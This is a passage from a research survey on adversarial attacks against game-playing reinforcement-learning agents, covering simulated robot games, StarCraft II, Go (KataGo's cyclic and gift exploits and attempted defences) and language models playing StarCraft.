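In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) use rock-paper-scissors to show why freezing the victim matters. An adversary facing a victim that always plays rock soon learns to play paper and wins every game, but it loses every game if the victim then switches to scissors.

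The attacker in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) must control the victim's opponent and be able to play unlimited games, but it doesn't need the victim's weights or any view inside its network. The victim is frozen, meaning it doesn't change during the attack. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then stop changing it. Some attacks use more access, such as the one in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which used the victim's own network to predict its replies.

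### Legal play and tampering

An adversarial policy can affect the victim only by playing the game. Other attacks change something that an ordinary opponent can't reach.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Adversarial policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained opponent | The opponent's moves | Yes |
| Input attack | The numbers the victim receives as its observation | No |
| Compromised teammate | One member of the victim's own team | No |
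| Action removal | The list of actions the victim may choose from | No |
| Search for bad situations | The position from which play starts | No |

In StarCraft II, an opponent can hide an army or send a misleading scout, but it can't make a building vanish from the victim's observation. A successful attack on the network's input therefore shows that the network is fragile, but it doesn't show that any sequence of legal moves would cause the same mistake.

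### Robots that win lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that control simulated robots in four games. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Sumo Humans is a wrestling match between two-legged robots, and Sumo Ants is one between four-legged robots.

OpenAI researchers had trained the victims by self-play against random past versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Each adversary trained for only 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Its reward depended only on the result, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

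In You Shall Not Pass, the best adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normal opponent. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend didn't stand up either.

An agent that falls over in Sumo Humans loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, which was worse than the normal opponents did.

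Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behavior would defeat the victims by having them play an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. These opponents won 30–50% of games in Kick and Defend, but less than 1% in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. In most cases, then, strange behavior alone was not enough, and the adversary had to find a particular kind that worked.

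In the most informative test, the researchers hid the adversary from the victim. They replaced the opponent's position in the victim's observation with a fixed value from the start of a typical game, and changed nothing else.

| Runner in You Shall Not Pass | Loses to the normal blocker | Loses to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Opponent hidden | 78% | 1% |

The runner did much worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, but it won 99% of its games when it couldn't see the adversary. The adversary's body was just as much in the way when hidden, so it had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. The results also form a cycle, in which the adversary beats the sighted runner, the blinded runner beats the adversary, and the sighted runner does better than the blinded one against normal opponents.

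The attack was much less effective in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest the reason is that the adversary controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 for an ant's joints and 24 for a humanoid's). Because there were only two kinds of body, it is hard to separate this effect from other differences, such as how easily a robot falls over.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but a runner trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker. One trained against both did better, although the normal blocker now beat it 57% of the time. New adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the first had. They had to use a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner, which suggests that the extra training had removed the original confusion.

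### Predicting the victim's next move

Bui and colleagues tried to make such adversaries stronger by training a third network, the imitator, to copy the victim. At each step the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives this prediction as an extra input. The two networks learn at the same time, so the imitator has to adapt to the new situations the adversary creates. In the enhanced version, the imitator is also rewarded for keeping the adversary's reward low, which makes it a tougher version of the victim.

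The table shows how often each opponent beat the original victims over 1,000 games, with wins plus draws in brackets. The third column is for an earlier method by Guo and colleagues, which rewards the adversary for the victim's losses as well as its own gains. Bui and colleagues use this reward too.

| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method | Guo and colleagues' method | Enhanced imitator |
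|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 80% (80%) | 89% (90%) |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% (38%) | 56% (56%) | 68% (68%) | 67% (67%) |
| Sumo Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
| Sumo Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

Imitation helped most in Sumo Humans, where the adversary won twice as often as with the best earlier method. It made no real difference in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, the adversary rarely won but usually avoided losing. Bui and colleagues explain that the victim can easily force a draw by jumping to the ground before the two players touch, so training pushed the adversary towards draws.

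The original attack looks weaker here than in Gleave and colleagues' results (56% instead of 86% in You Shall Not Pass). One likely reason is that they reported the best of five adversaries. An attacker can also train several and keep the best, since it needs only one that works, but the 86% overstates what a single training run usually achieves.

To test how much the predictions mattered, Bui and colleagues hid the victim from the trained adversaries. In Sumo Humans, the basic version of their method still won 69% of games, while the two earlier methods won 1% or less. However, the basic version's adversary wasn't fully blind, because the imitator could still see the victim. In Kick and Defend, hiding the victim changed none of the results, which suggests that those adversaries hadn't been reacting to it.

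### Attacks in StarCraft II

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) attacked an agent that directs a small army in StarCraft II. They used two custom maps based on military exercises. On one, the agent's army must cross a dry riverbed and attack, and on the other it must defend. The agent controls five groups of units and can order each to do nothing or to attack one of nine areas. The enemy follows a script.

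The attacker changes the agent's observation just before the agent receives it, using the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the true observation, and L measures how far the network's output is from the action it currently prefers. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each number in the observation would increase L. The attack moves each number by ε in the direction that increases L. The attack needs the victim's weights to calculate the gradient, which is far more access than an opponent would have.

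In most of the tests, even an ε of 0.05 or 0.08 sharply reduced the typical reward. At 0.1, the agent sent troops to areas with no enemies. Its aircraft, which were crucial in the riverbed battle, finished with an average of 2% of their health, while the enemy's aircraft kept 77%. On the defensive map, the army retreated from the enemy instead of pursuing it. Dabholkar and colleagues report rewards, casualties and remaining health, but don't give win rates in the text.

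The attack had little effect on a badly trained agent, or on one trained with a good method but stopped early. These poorly trained networks gave almost the same output for slightly different observations. An agent that ignores what it sees can't be misled by it, as with the blinded runner, but this robustness is hardly useful because the agent can't respond to a real enemy either.

Two other studies attacked teams in SMAC, a set of small StarCraft II battles. Both used the 2s3z map, where each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots, and both targeted one Stalker on the victims' team. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the attacker first learned which actions by that Stalker would hurt the team most. When the attacker controlled the Stalker directly, the two most effective versions of the attack made the team lose every battle. The attacker then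 altered the Stalker's observations so that its own network would choose those actions. The most effective version of this attack lowered the team's reward by 10.62, almost as much as the 10.65 from direct control.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also altered one Stalker's observations, against a team trained with the QMIX algorithm. Over ten runs, its attack reduced the team's reward and win rate more than several general-purpose attacks did. It also reduced the reward more than a method designed for cooperative teams.

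The 2020 study calls its first step learning an "adversarial policy", but the attacker controls a member of the victims' team. Neither study involves an enemy that wins by legal play. The losses are also hard to interpret, because a team of five would struggle with an attacker controlling one of its Stalkers, however well the other four units played. The varied enemy scripts in SMAC-HARD are closer to legal attacks, and they beat many trained teams. But they aren't adversarial policies either, because they were a general test for all teams.

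### When the attacker is a teammate

The compromised Stalker is an example of a wider problem in cooperative games. A partner trained to minimize the victim's reward can simply refuse to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage, because the partner shares the reward and so lowers its own too.

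Suppose two people carrying a table through a building have to choose the same door. The numbers are the reward they both receive (the structure follows an example in the paper).

| Victim's choice | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner drops the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose two agents have to carry a table together, and an adversarial partner always drops it. The victim gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing from practising with this partner. A partner that goes right when the victim expects it to go left is much more useful, because the victim could have adapted.

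Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the partner to be rational, which they define as playing a best response to at least one possible teammate:

minimize the victim's reward, subject to π_partner ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

Going right is allowed because it is the best choice when the teammate also goes right. Dropping the table is ruled out because it is never the best choice.

This condition is hard to impose directly on a neural network, so the researchers add another agent, the manipulator. The partner trains only with the manipulator and tries to do well with it. The manipulator acts so that the partner learns habits that will cause trouble for the victim. To do this, it calculates how its actions will change the partner's next learning steps. After training, they discard the manipulator and pair the partner with the victim.

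The method was also tested in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A victim trained by self-play scored 240 with its usual partner but only 4.6 with a partner trained by the new method. The victim's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the new partner had learned to move counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Moving counterclockwise is a sensible way to play, so the victim's failure to adapt to it is a real blind spot.

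In a second game, two agents must collect coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. The naive attack collected no coins, which reduced every victim's score to zero, so the scores didn't show which victims were robust. A rational attack, which searched for partners that another agent could do well with, cut the self-play victim's score from 0.98 to 0.16. A victim trained with a related version of the method scored 0.84 under the same attack.

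None of this is necessary in a one-against-one game of StarCraft II, where one player's loss is the other's gain. An opponent that hurts the victim is already acting in its own interest, so the rationality condition has no effect.

### Situations that a football agent misjudges

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduced MADRID, a method that also tests whether another agent could have done better. MADRID searches for starting positions that the victim handles badly, and doesn't train an opponent. The victim was TiZero, an agent that learned simulated 11-against-11 football through self-play, reward shaping and a handmade series of lessons.

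MADRID groups game situations into 160 cells by the ball's position on the pitch. For each cell and each of several reference policies, it stores the situation with the highest regret found so far. Regret is how much better the reference policy would have done than TiZero from the same position. MADRID repeatedly picks a stored situation, changes it slightly, and measures TiZero's regret in the new one. If the regret is higher, the new situation replaces the stored one.

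A search for low scores alone would mostly find hopeless positions. Suppose TiZero scores from a position 5% of the time. If the reference policy does no better, the position is just difficult, but if it scores 60% of the time, TiZero is making a mistake. Keeping one situation per cell also prevents the search from returning many copies of the same mistake.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports that the search found weak finishing and errors with the offside rule. But MADRID places the players and the ball itself, so a further test is needed to show whether an opponent can steer a real match into the same situations.

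### Attacking with a partial view

An attacker in StarCraft II would also face the fog of war. Ma and colleagues studied this problem with SUB-PLAY, which trains adversaries that can't always see their victims. They used two simple games in which a team of predators chases a team of faster prey. The attacker controls the prey, and its victims, the predators, can see everything.

SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each number of victims an adversary might see. With three victims there are four policies, for seeing none, one, two or all three. During play, each adversary counts the victims in view and switches to the matching policy.

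Some of these cases are rare. If an adversary sees each of N victims with probability μ, independently of the others, it sees exactly k of them with probability

C(N, k) · μᵏ · (1 − μ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k victims from N. With three victims and μ = 0.75, it sees all three 42% of the time and none only 1.6% of the time. The policy for seeing nobody would get very little practice, so SUB-PLAY gives it some of the experience collected in similar cases. The rarer a case is, the more it borrows.

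Ma and colleagues measured how often the predators caught or bumped into the prey. On average, SUB-PLAY reduced the rate to 52% of its baseline when observations went missing at random, 56% when the prey could see only a limited distance, and 59% when a forest hid agents from view. These reductions were 27–50% larger than those from ordinary training against a frozen victim.

The baseline is weak, however, because its prey moved in a straight line at a fixed speed and changed direction only after a collision. Much of the reduction may come from the trained prey learning to run away. They mostly fled to the edge of the map at top speed, which sounds more like good play than an exploit. SUB-PLAY also did better than prey trained by self-play in nearly every test, which is better evidence that practising against the particular victims helped.

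Seeing only part of the game makes an attack harder to train, but the attack worked even when the adversaries couldn't see the victims at all. In some tests, hiding a quarter of the information from them improved the attack, perhaps because they had less to learn from.

### Taking away actions

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker that removes some of the victim's legal actions before it chooses, for example by forbidding a raise at a certain point in a poker hand. The attacker controls the environment here, so this is not an adversarial policy. Kujur tested the attack in Kuhn and Leduc poker, two very small versions of the game, and in larger versions of Leduc with more cards. The attacker learned which actions to remove, and the comparison removed them at random. These are the victim's average results per hand:

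| Game | Situations the victim can face | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| Leduc with 10 ranks | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| Leduc with 20 ranks | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In a separate test in Leduc poker, the learned attack and the other attack affected the same number of situations, but the victim lost more than twice as much against the learned one (−2.32 compared with −1.03). The learned attack's advantage therefore did not come only from removing more actions. The learned attack also worked in a grid game, where it reduced a fleeing player's average score from 0.70 to −0.58.

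Kujur approximates the damage as

loss ≈ Σ ρ(h) · [Q(h, best action) − Q(h, forced action)]

where ρ(h) is how often the victim reaches situation h and Q is the expected result of an action there. If the victim reaches a decision in half of its hands, and losing its best option there costs 2 chips, the attack costs about 1 chip per hand. The attacker should therefore concentrate on decisions that are both common and important.

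The victims kept training after the actions disappeared but did not recover. This may be due more to the game than to the victims, since even a perfect player might do badly without its best moves. A StarCraft II player can sometimes take away an opponent's options within the rules, such as by destroying the only building that lets the opponent produce anti-aircraft units. But the opponent can see the attack coming and defend the building.

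### Street Fighter and Dota 2

The Street Fighter test in Ding's thesis, where newly trained opponents won 88–100% of the time, first appeared in *FightLadder* (2024). In the same test, an agent trained only against the game's built-in AI lost 99% of its games, whichever side of the screen it played on, so the five methods that use two learning players helped only a little.

The victims weren't especially strong players, however. The built-in AI could beat all but the best few agents in the comparison. A newly trained opponent might therefore have won partly by being better at Street Fighter, without relying on a blind spot. Testing it against agents it hadn't trained against could show whether this was the case. The robot experiments don't leave this doubt, because an adversary that lies on the ground is plainly not a good player.

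OpenAI Five, a much stronger agent, plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, and OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. OpenAI reported that the agent won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games (99.4%) and that 29 teams were responsible for its 42 losses. At least one team must have won more than once, but the totals don't show how the teams won or whether any repeat winner had found a trick it could reuse.

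A clearer example came in 2017 from OpenAI's earlier agent, which played one-on-one Dota 2. Some players beat it by luring its computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the agent's undefended tower fell. As with MaNa's raids on AlphaStar, people found this weakness without any training algorithm.

### Would it work in the full game of StarCraft II?

Researchers may not have published any study in which they train a separate adversary to beat a frozen full-game StarCraft II agent. The exploiters in AlphaStar's league come closest, but their targets kept learning. We can only estimate how well results from other games would carry over to StarCraft II.

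The amount of training required may not be the main obstacle. The robot adversaries trained for 1.5–3% as many steps as their victims. AlphaStar's main agents trained for about 190 billion steps each, so the same share would be roughly 3 to 6 billion steps. A main exploiter in the league could already train for up to 4 billion steps before it had to restart.

Exploration would be harder in StarCraft II, however. A robot that flails at random soon ends up on the ground, and it can then learn whether this confuses the victim. Random commands in StarCraft II don't produce a coherent strategy, so the adversary would almost certainly have to start by imitating human play, as AlphaStar's exploiters did. It would then be most likely to find weaknesses that human-like strategies expose, such as a poor response to cannon rushes.

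The victims' training also differed. The robots had trained only against past versions of their opponents, while AlphaStar had trained against hundreds of frozen exploiters, which had probably removed the weaknesses that were easiest to exploit. The Street Fighter agents had trained in a similar league and still lost nearly every game, but that league was much smaller and its agents were weaker.

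The hidden-opponent test would be harder to interpret in StarCraft II, because an agent that can't see enemy units can't fight them. Researchers could instead hide one kind of unit or building at a time and look for cases where the victim does better without that information. They would also need a level of access to the agent that outsiders never had with AlphaStar.

The strongest reason to expect such an attack to work is that people have already done something similar. In a single game, MaNa found a raid that AlphaStar kept answering badly, and two of the professionals who played ROA-Star drew level after falling behind. A program that played millions of games could search far more thoroughly, if it first learned to play well enough to reach the situations where the agent plays badly.

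## Can a known weakness be trained away? What happened in Go

Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly in Go, using KataGo, a program that David Wu introduced in 2019 and that has since become far stronger than any human player. Anyone can download it, including old versions of its neural network, so researchers can attack it, try to repair it and check each other's results. It should also be hard to exploit, because Go has no hidden information and looking many moves ahead gives KataGo a chance to correct its network's mistakes.

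### A few rules

Black and White take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The empty points beside a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last of them captures the group and removes it from the board. Players call a group dead if its owner can't save it from capture. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

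KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. A tree search uses the network to try out sequences of moves. Researchers measure the search's size in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

### The cyclic attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. In one game they analysed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10.

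At move 20, the adversary began building a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead. The adversary played most of its other stones near the edges and left the centre to KataGo, whose stones came to surround the square in a ring, a single group that loops around and joins itself.

Starting at move 74, the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. Losing the ring cost KataGo the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

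Wu's explanation is that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round, and the network can't detect that it has returned to its starting point. It then counts the same liberties again, so a ring with four liberties might look as safe as one with a dozen. The ring shape does seem to be the cause. Wang's team compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but barely affected the score or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

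### How much does search help?

The table shows how often the adversary beat the strongest KataGo network of the time.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true win rate at 10 million visits could be between about 58% and 84%. That much search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so it isn't a practical defence.

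Search helps only if it looks far enough ahead to find the capture. In 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins against a version with less search. Either the adversary had learned to set deeper traps, or the shallow ones no longer worked. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions that it had gone on to lose but could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time.

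Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor). The team estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate was 10%.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it reached only a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. KataGo must therefore have a specific weakness that the adversary exploits.

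### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He is an expert player, though *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, describes him as an amateur. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on the server at the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

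Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It predicts every opponent's replies with KataGo's network, so it often prepares for the wrong move. A person who understands the attack can adjust when the opponent does something else.

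Keeping a program private may not protect it, because an attacker could train an adversary against a public program, work out how the adversary wins, and use the same strategy against the private one.

### Did KataGo lose on a technicality?

The first version of this research, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, relied on a different trick, and many Go players were unimpressed. The pass adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones across the much larger area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, ending the game. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won easily. But the computer rules used counted the stones as alive, so KataGo got no points for the area around them.

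Critics objected that KataGo had passed when a sensible person would. The researchers replied that KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and received the current rules as an input. They had also turned off its optional settings for more human-like play. Unfamiliar rules therefore don't explain the loss. Their reply seems right, but the weakness would hardly matter in a game between people.

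The cyclic attack is a better answer to the objection. The team first programmed KataGo not to pass while passing could still change the result, and the pass adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. Repeating the training against the patched program produced the cyclic adversary, which beats KataGo with or without the patch. It wins by capturing a huge group, and losing such a group is disastrous under any normal scoring rule.

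### Three defences

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. KataGo learns mainly through self-play, and he started about 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used even a little search. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

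Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, final version 2025). Several of them had worked on the original attack. The next table shows the main attacks that beat each defence. The last column compares the total compute used to train the attack with that used to train the program it attacked.

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attack's win rate | Relative cost |
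|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Constructed positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Constructed positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
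| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Constructed positions.** The gift attack was new and depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position. As *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers it two stones. The adversary captures them. KataGo would normally capture a stone in return, but superko forbids this because it would restore the position from before the gift. The adversary can then save a group that had been dead, which often decides the game.

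A person would avoid KataGo's mistake by not offering the stones. The mistake is odd because its network's input includes a list of the moves that superko forbids. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. He suspects that the network has overgeneralized, since the rule almost never matters and the same shape is usually harmless.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero (0 of 200 games), and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng's team then trained another cyclic adversary, which built a bigger, more oblong ring and won more than half its games against the repaired network.

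**Repeated rounds.** The second defence automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. To preserve KataGo's skill at normal Go, they used the adversary in 18% of its training games and self-play in the rest. The final KataGo was still superhuman but somewhat weaker, losing 66% of its games to the original version.

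With moderate search, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. The final adversary still beat it by using a very small group inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues report that this adversary won 90% of games, evidently at a lower search level than those in the table. To a person, the differences between these attacks are minor, because capturing the stones inside the ring before losing the ring itself works against all of them.

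The defence did make KataGo harder for a new attacker to beat. Two adversaries that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. It is unclear whether more training would have helped them, since the original adversary had also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against more search.

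**A vision transformer.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from nearby points. Tseng and colleagues credit Wu with suggesting that such a network learns a local way of judging groups, which fails on large rings. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu adds that rings large and weak enough to cause trouble probably arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. Learning a more complicated method would use some of the network's capacity and rarely help.

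A transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might avoid the problem. The team trained one from scratch, and with 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals. But the original cyclic adversary, which had never played the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. That extra training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. The adversary's relative training compute is high in the table because the transformer itself had received little training.

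Convolution therefore can't fully explain the weakness. Tseng's team consider self-play a likely cause, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The transformer also became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger.

### An endless supply, or one stubborn fault?

These results allow two conclusions. Programs like KataGo may have an almost endless supply of weaknesses, so that repairing one only sends attackers to the next. Or KataGo may have a few related faults, which enough training will gradually shrink. Gleave leans towards pessimism, telling Scientific American that the vulnerabilities "will be difficult to eliminate".

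Years of attacks on KataGo have revealed only three distinct faults, the pass trick, the gift and the ring, though the ring has many versions. Programmers stopped the pass trick with a simple rule, and a few months of training removed the known form of the gift. Wu points out that rings can differ in a vast number of ways, including their size, their liberties and whether the stones inside are alive. Each adversary settles on a version that works, and its training doesn't reward it for finding others. On this view, new attacks keep succeeding because KataGo learns about particular rings but not the general idea, which a person grasps at once.

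There is also weak evidence that training reduces the number of attacks that work. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because few others still worked. But the next adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of additional training to beat the May 2024 network, while its predecessor had needed 1,098 against the December 2023 network. It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with its predecessor's 27%. The predecessor had apparently not found the best available attack, so its difficulties are little evidence of how secure KataGo had become.

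The evidence seems to fit a few broad faults better than endless unrelated ones. This helps a defender only a little, because a broad fault can have thousands of versions. These experiments also don't rule out training as a fix. Wu devoted well under 1% of KataGo's practice games to the problem, and in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Producing varied attacks with less computing might change the outcome considerably.

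Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". This describes the 2024 networks well but is less certain for the current ones. KataGo's training continued, and in May 2026 the release notes for version 1.16.5 still included a request for volunteers to contribute computing power. The program also gained support for transformers in 2026. No test of its newest networks against freshly trained adversaries appears to have been published.

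### What carries over to StarCraft II?

The difference between old and new attacks should carry over to StarCraft II. If developers taught an agent like AlphaStar to stop every cannon rush in its replay collection, that would be like KataGo learning to beat the original cyclic adversary. To test the improved agent against new attacks, they would still have to freeze it and train a new opponent to beat it. That opponent might win by hiding the cannons somewhere else or building them a minute later.

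AlphaStar's league already works somewhat like the nine rounds in Go, and it seems to have a similar bottleneck. Finding attacks was the resource-intensive part in Go, and the exploiters in smaller StarCraft leagues fell behind their targets. Both Go papers suggest that training a varied population, as AlphaStar did, may produce more robust agents than self-play, but neither tested this.

Search is a major difference between KataGo and AlphaStar. AlphaStar chooses its actions directly from its network, so the closest comparison is KataGo without search, which lost every game to the cyclic adversary. Search also made the gift attack and the separately trained adversaries much less effective, and a StarCraft agent lacks that protection. Adding search would be difficult because the agent would have to simulate an opponent it can't fully see, thousands of steps ahead and in real time.

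The same obstacles make the attack harder to copy. In StarCraft II, an attacker doesn't know exactly what the victim has seen, and a trick may fail because the attacker carries it out badly or a scout happens to pass by. A Go player who understands the cyclic attack has time to place each stone correctly.

Hidden information also makes failures harder to diagnose. In Go, an expert can often identify the move that lost the game and check whether KataGo still misjudges the position after one stone changes. If a StarCraft agent loses to a hidden attack, researchers first have to rule out poor scouting.

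## How well do language models, and the programs they write, play StarCraft?

The agents described so far learned StarCraft by playing it or by imitating replays. A language model's training text probably included a lot about the game, so researchers have tested whether it can play without practice or replays. In some tests, the model makes decisions during the game, usually from a written summary of what is happening. In others, it writes a program beforehand, which then plays without the model. The programs have done much better against the game's built-in AI.

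### Playing from a written summary

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* introduced TextStarCraft II, an interface that describes the state of the game to a language model in words and numbers. The model chooses high-level actions, such as attacking or defending, and handwritten routines similar to TStarBot1's macro-actions turn these into commands for individual units.

A game produces far more text than a model can usefully read, so the paper adds Chain of Summarization (CoS), a method that condenses recent observations into a short summary for the model to act on. Most of the ten models tested with the interface could beat the built-in AI at level 5.

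Wu and Hu tried to improve on this with EpicStar, which adds a memory of past victories. To fill the memory, they had a rule-based agent play 20 games against levels 6 and 7. They kept five of its wins and split them into 4,592 episodes, each recording a time, a situation and the action taken.

In a new game, EpicStar looks up the episodes from the same point in game time, ranks them by how closely they match the current situation, and normally repeats the action from the best match. At intervals it also queries the language model for new actions, which wait in a queue until the memory provides no action. Because it queries the model less often, EpicStar uses only 14.5% as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as CoS does with the same models.

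| Built-in AI | Language model | CoS win rate | EpicStar win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 55% | 57.5% |
| Level 5 | GPT-4-turbo | 60% | 75% |
| Level 5 | GPT-4o-mini | Not tested | 67.5% |
| Level 5 | GPT-4o | Not tested | 65% |
| Level 6 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.3% | 15% |
| Level 6 | GPT-4o-mini | Not tested | 30% |
| Level 6 | GPT-4o | Not tested | 27.5% |

EpicStar played 40 games for each result, except with GPT-4-turbo, where it played only 20 because of the model's cost. It won 15 of those 20 games, so its true win rate with GPT-4-turbo could be from about 51% to 91%, a range that includes the baseline's 60%. Wu and Hu also took the CoS figures from the earlier paper instead of running CoS again. They tested EpicStar on two newly introduced maps and changed the routines behind the attack and defend actions, so some of the difference may come from the test conditions.

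It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. Wu and Hu tested the GPT-4o-mini version of EpicStar without the step that requests new actions. In their published algorithm, only that step calls the language model, so the reduced agent was apparently just repeating actions from the rule-based agent's wins. It still won 60% of its games at level 5, matching the best CoS result. At level 6 it won 7 of 40 games, compared with 12 for the full system. The language model may have helped against the harder opponent, but a difference of five wins could easily be luck.

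Even the full system struggled against early aggression. At level 6, it won one of eight games against the built-in AI's rush strategy and one of eight against its timing attacks. All four language models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't show what current models could do with the same memory.

### Thinking while the game continues

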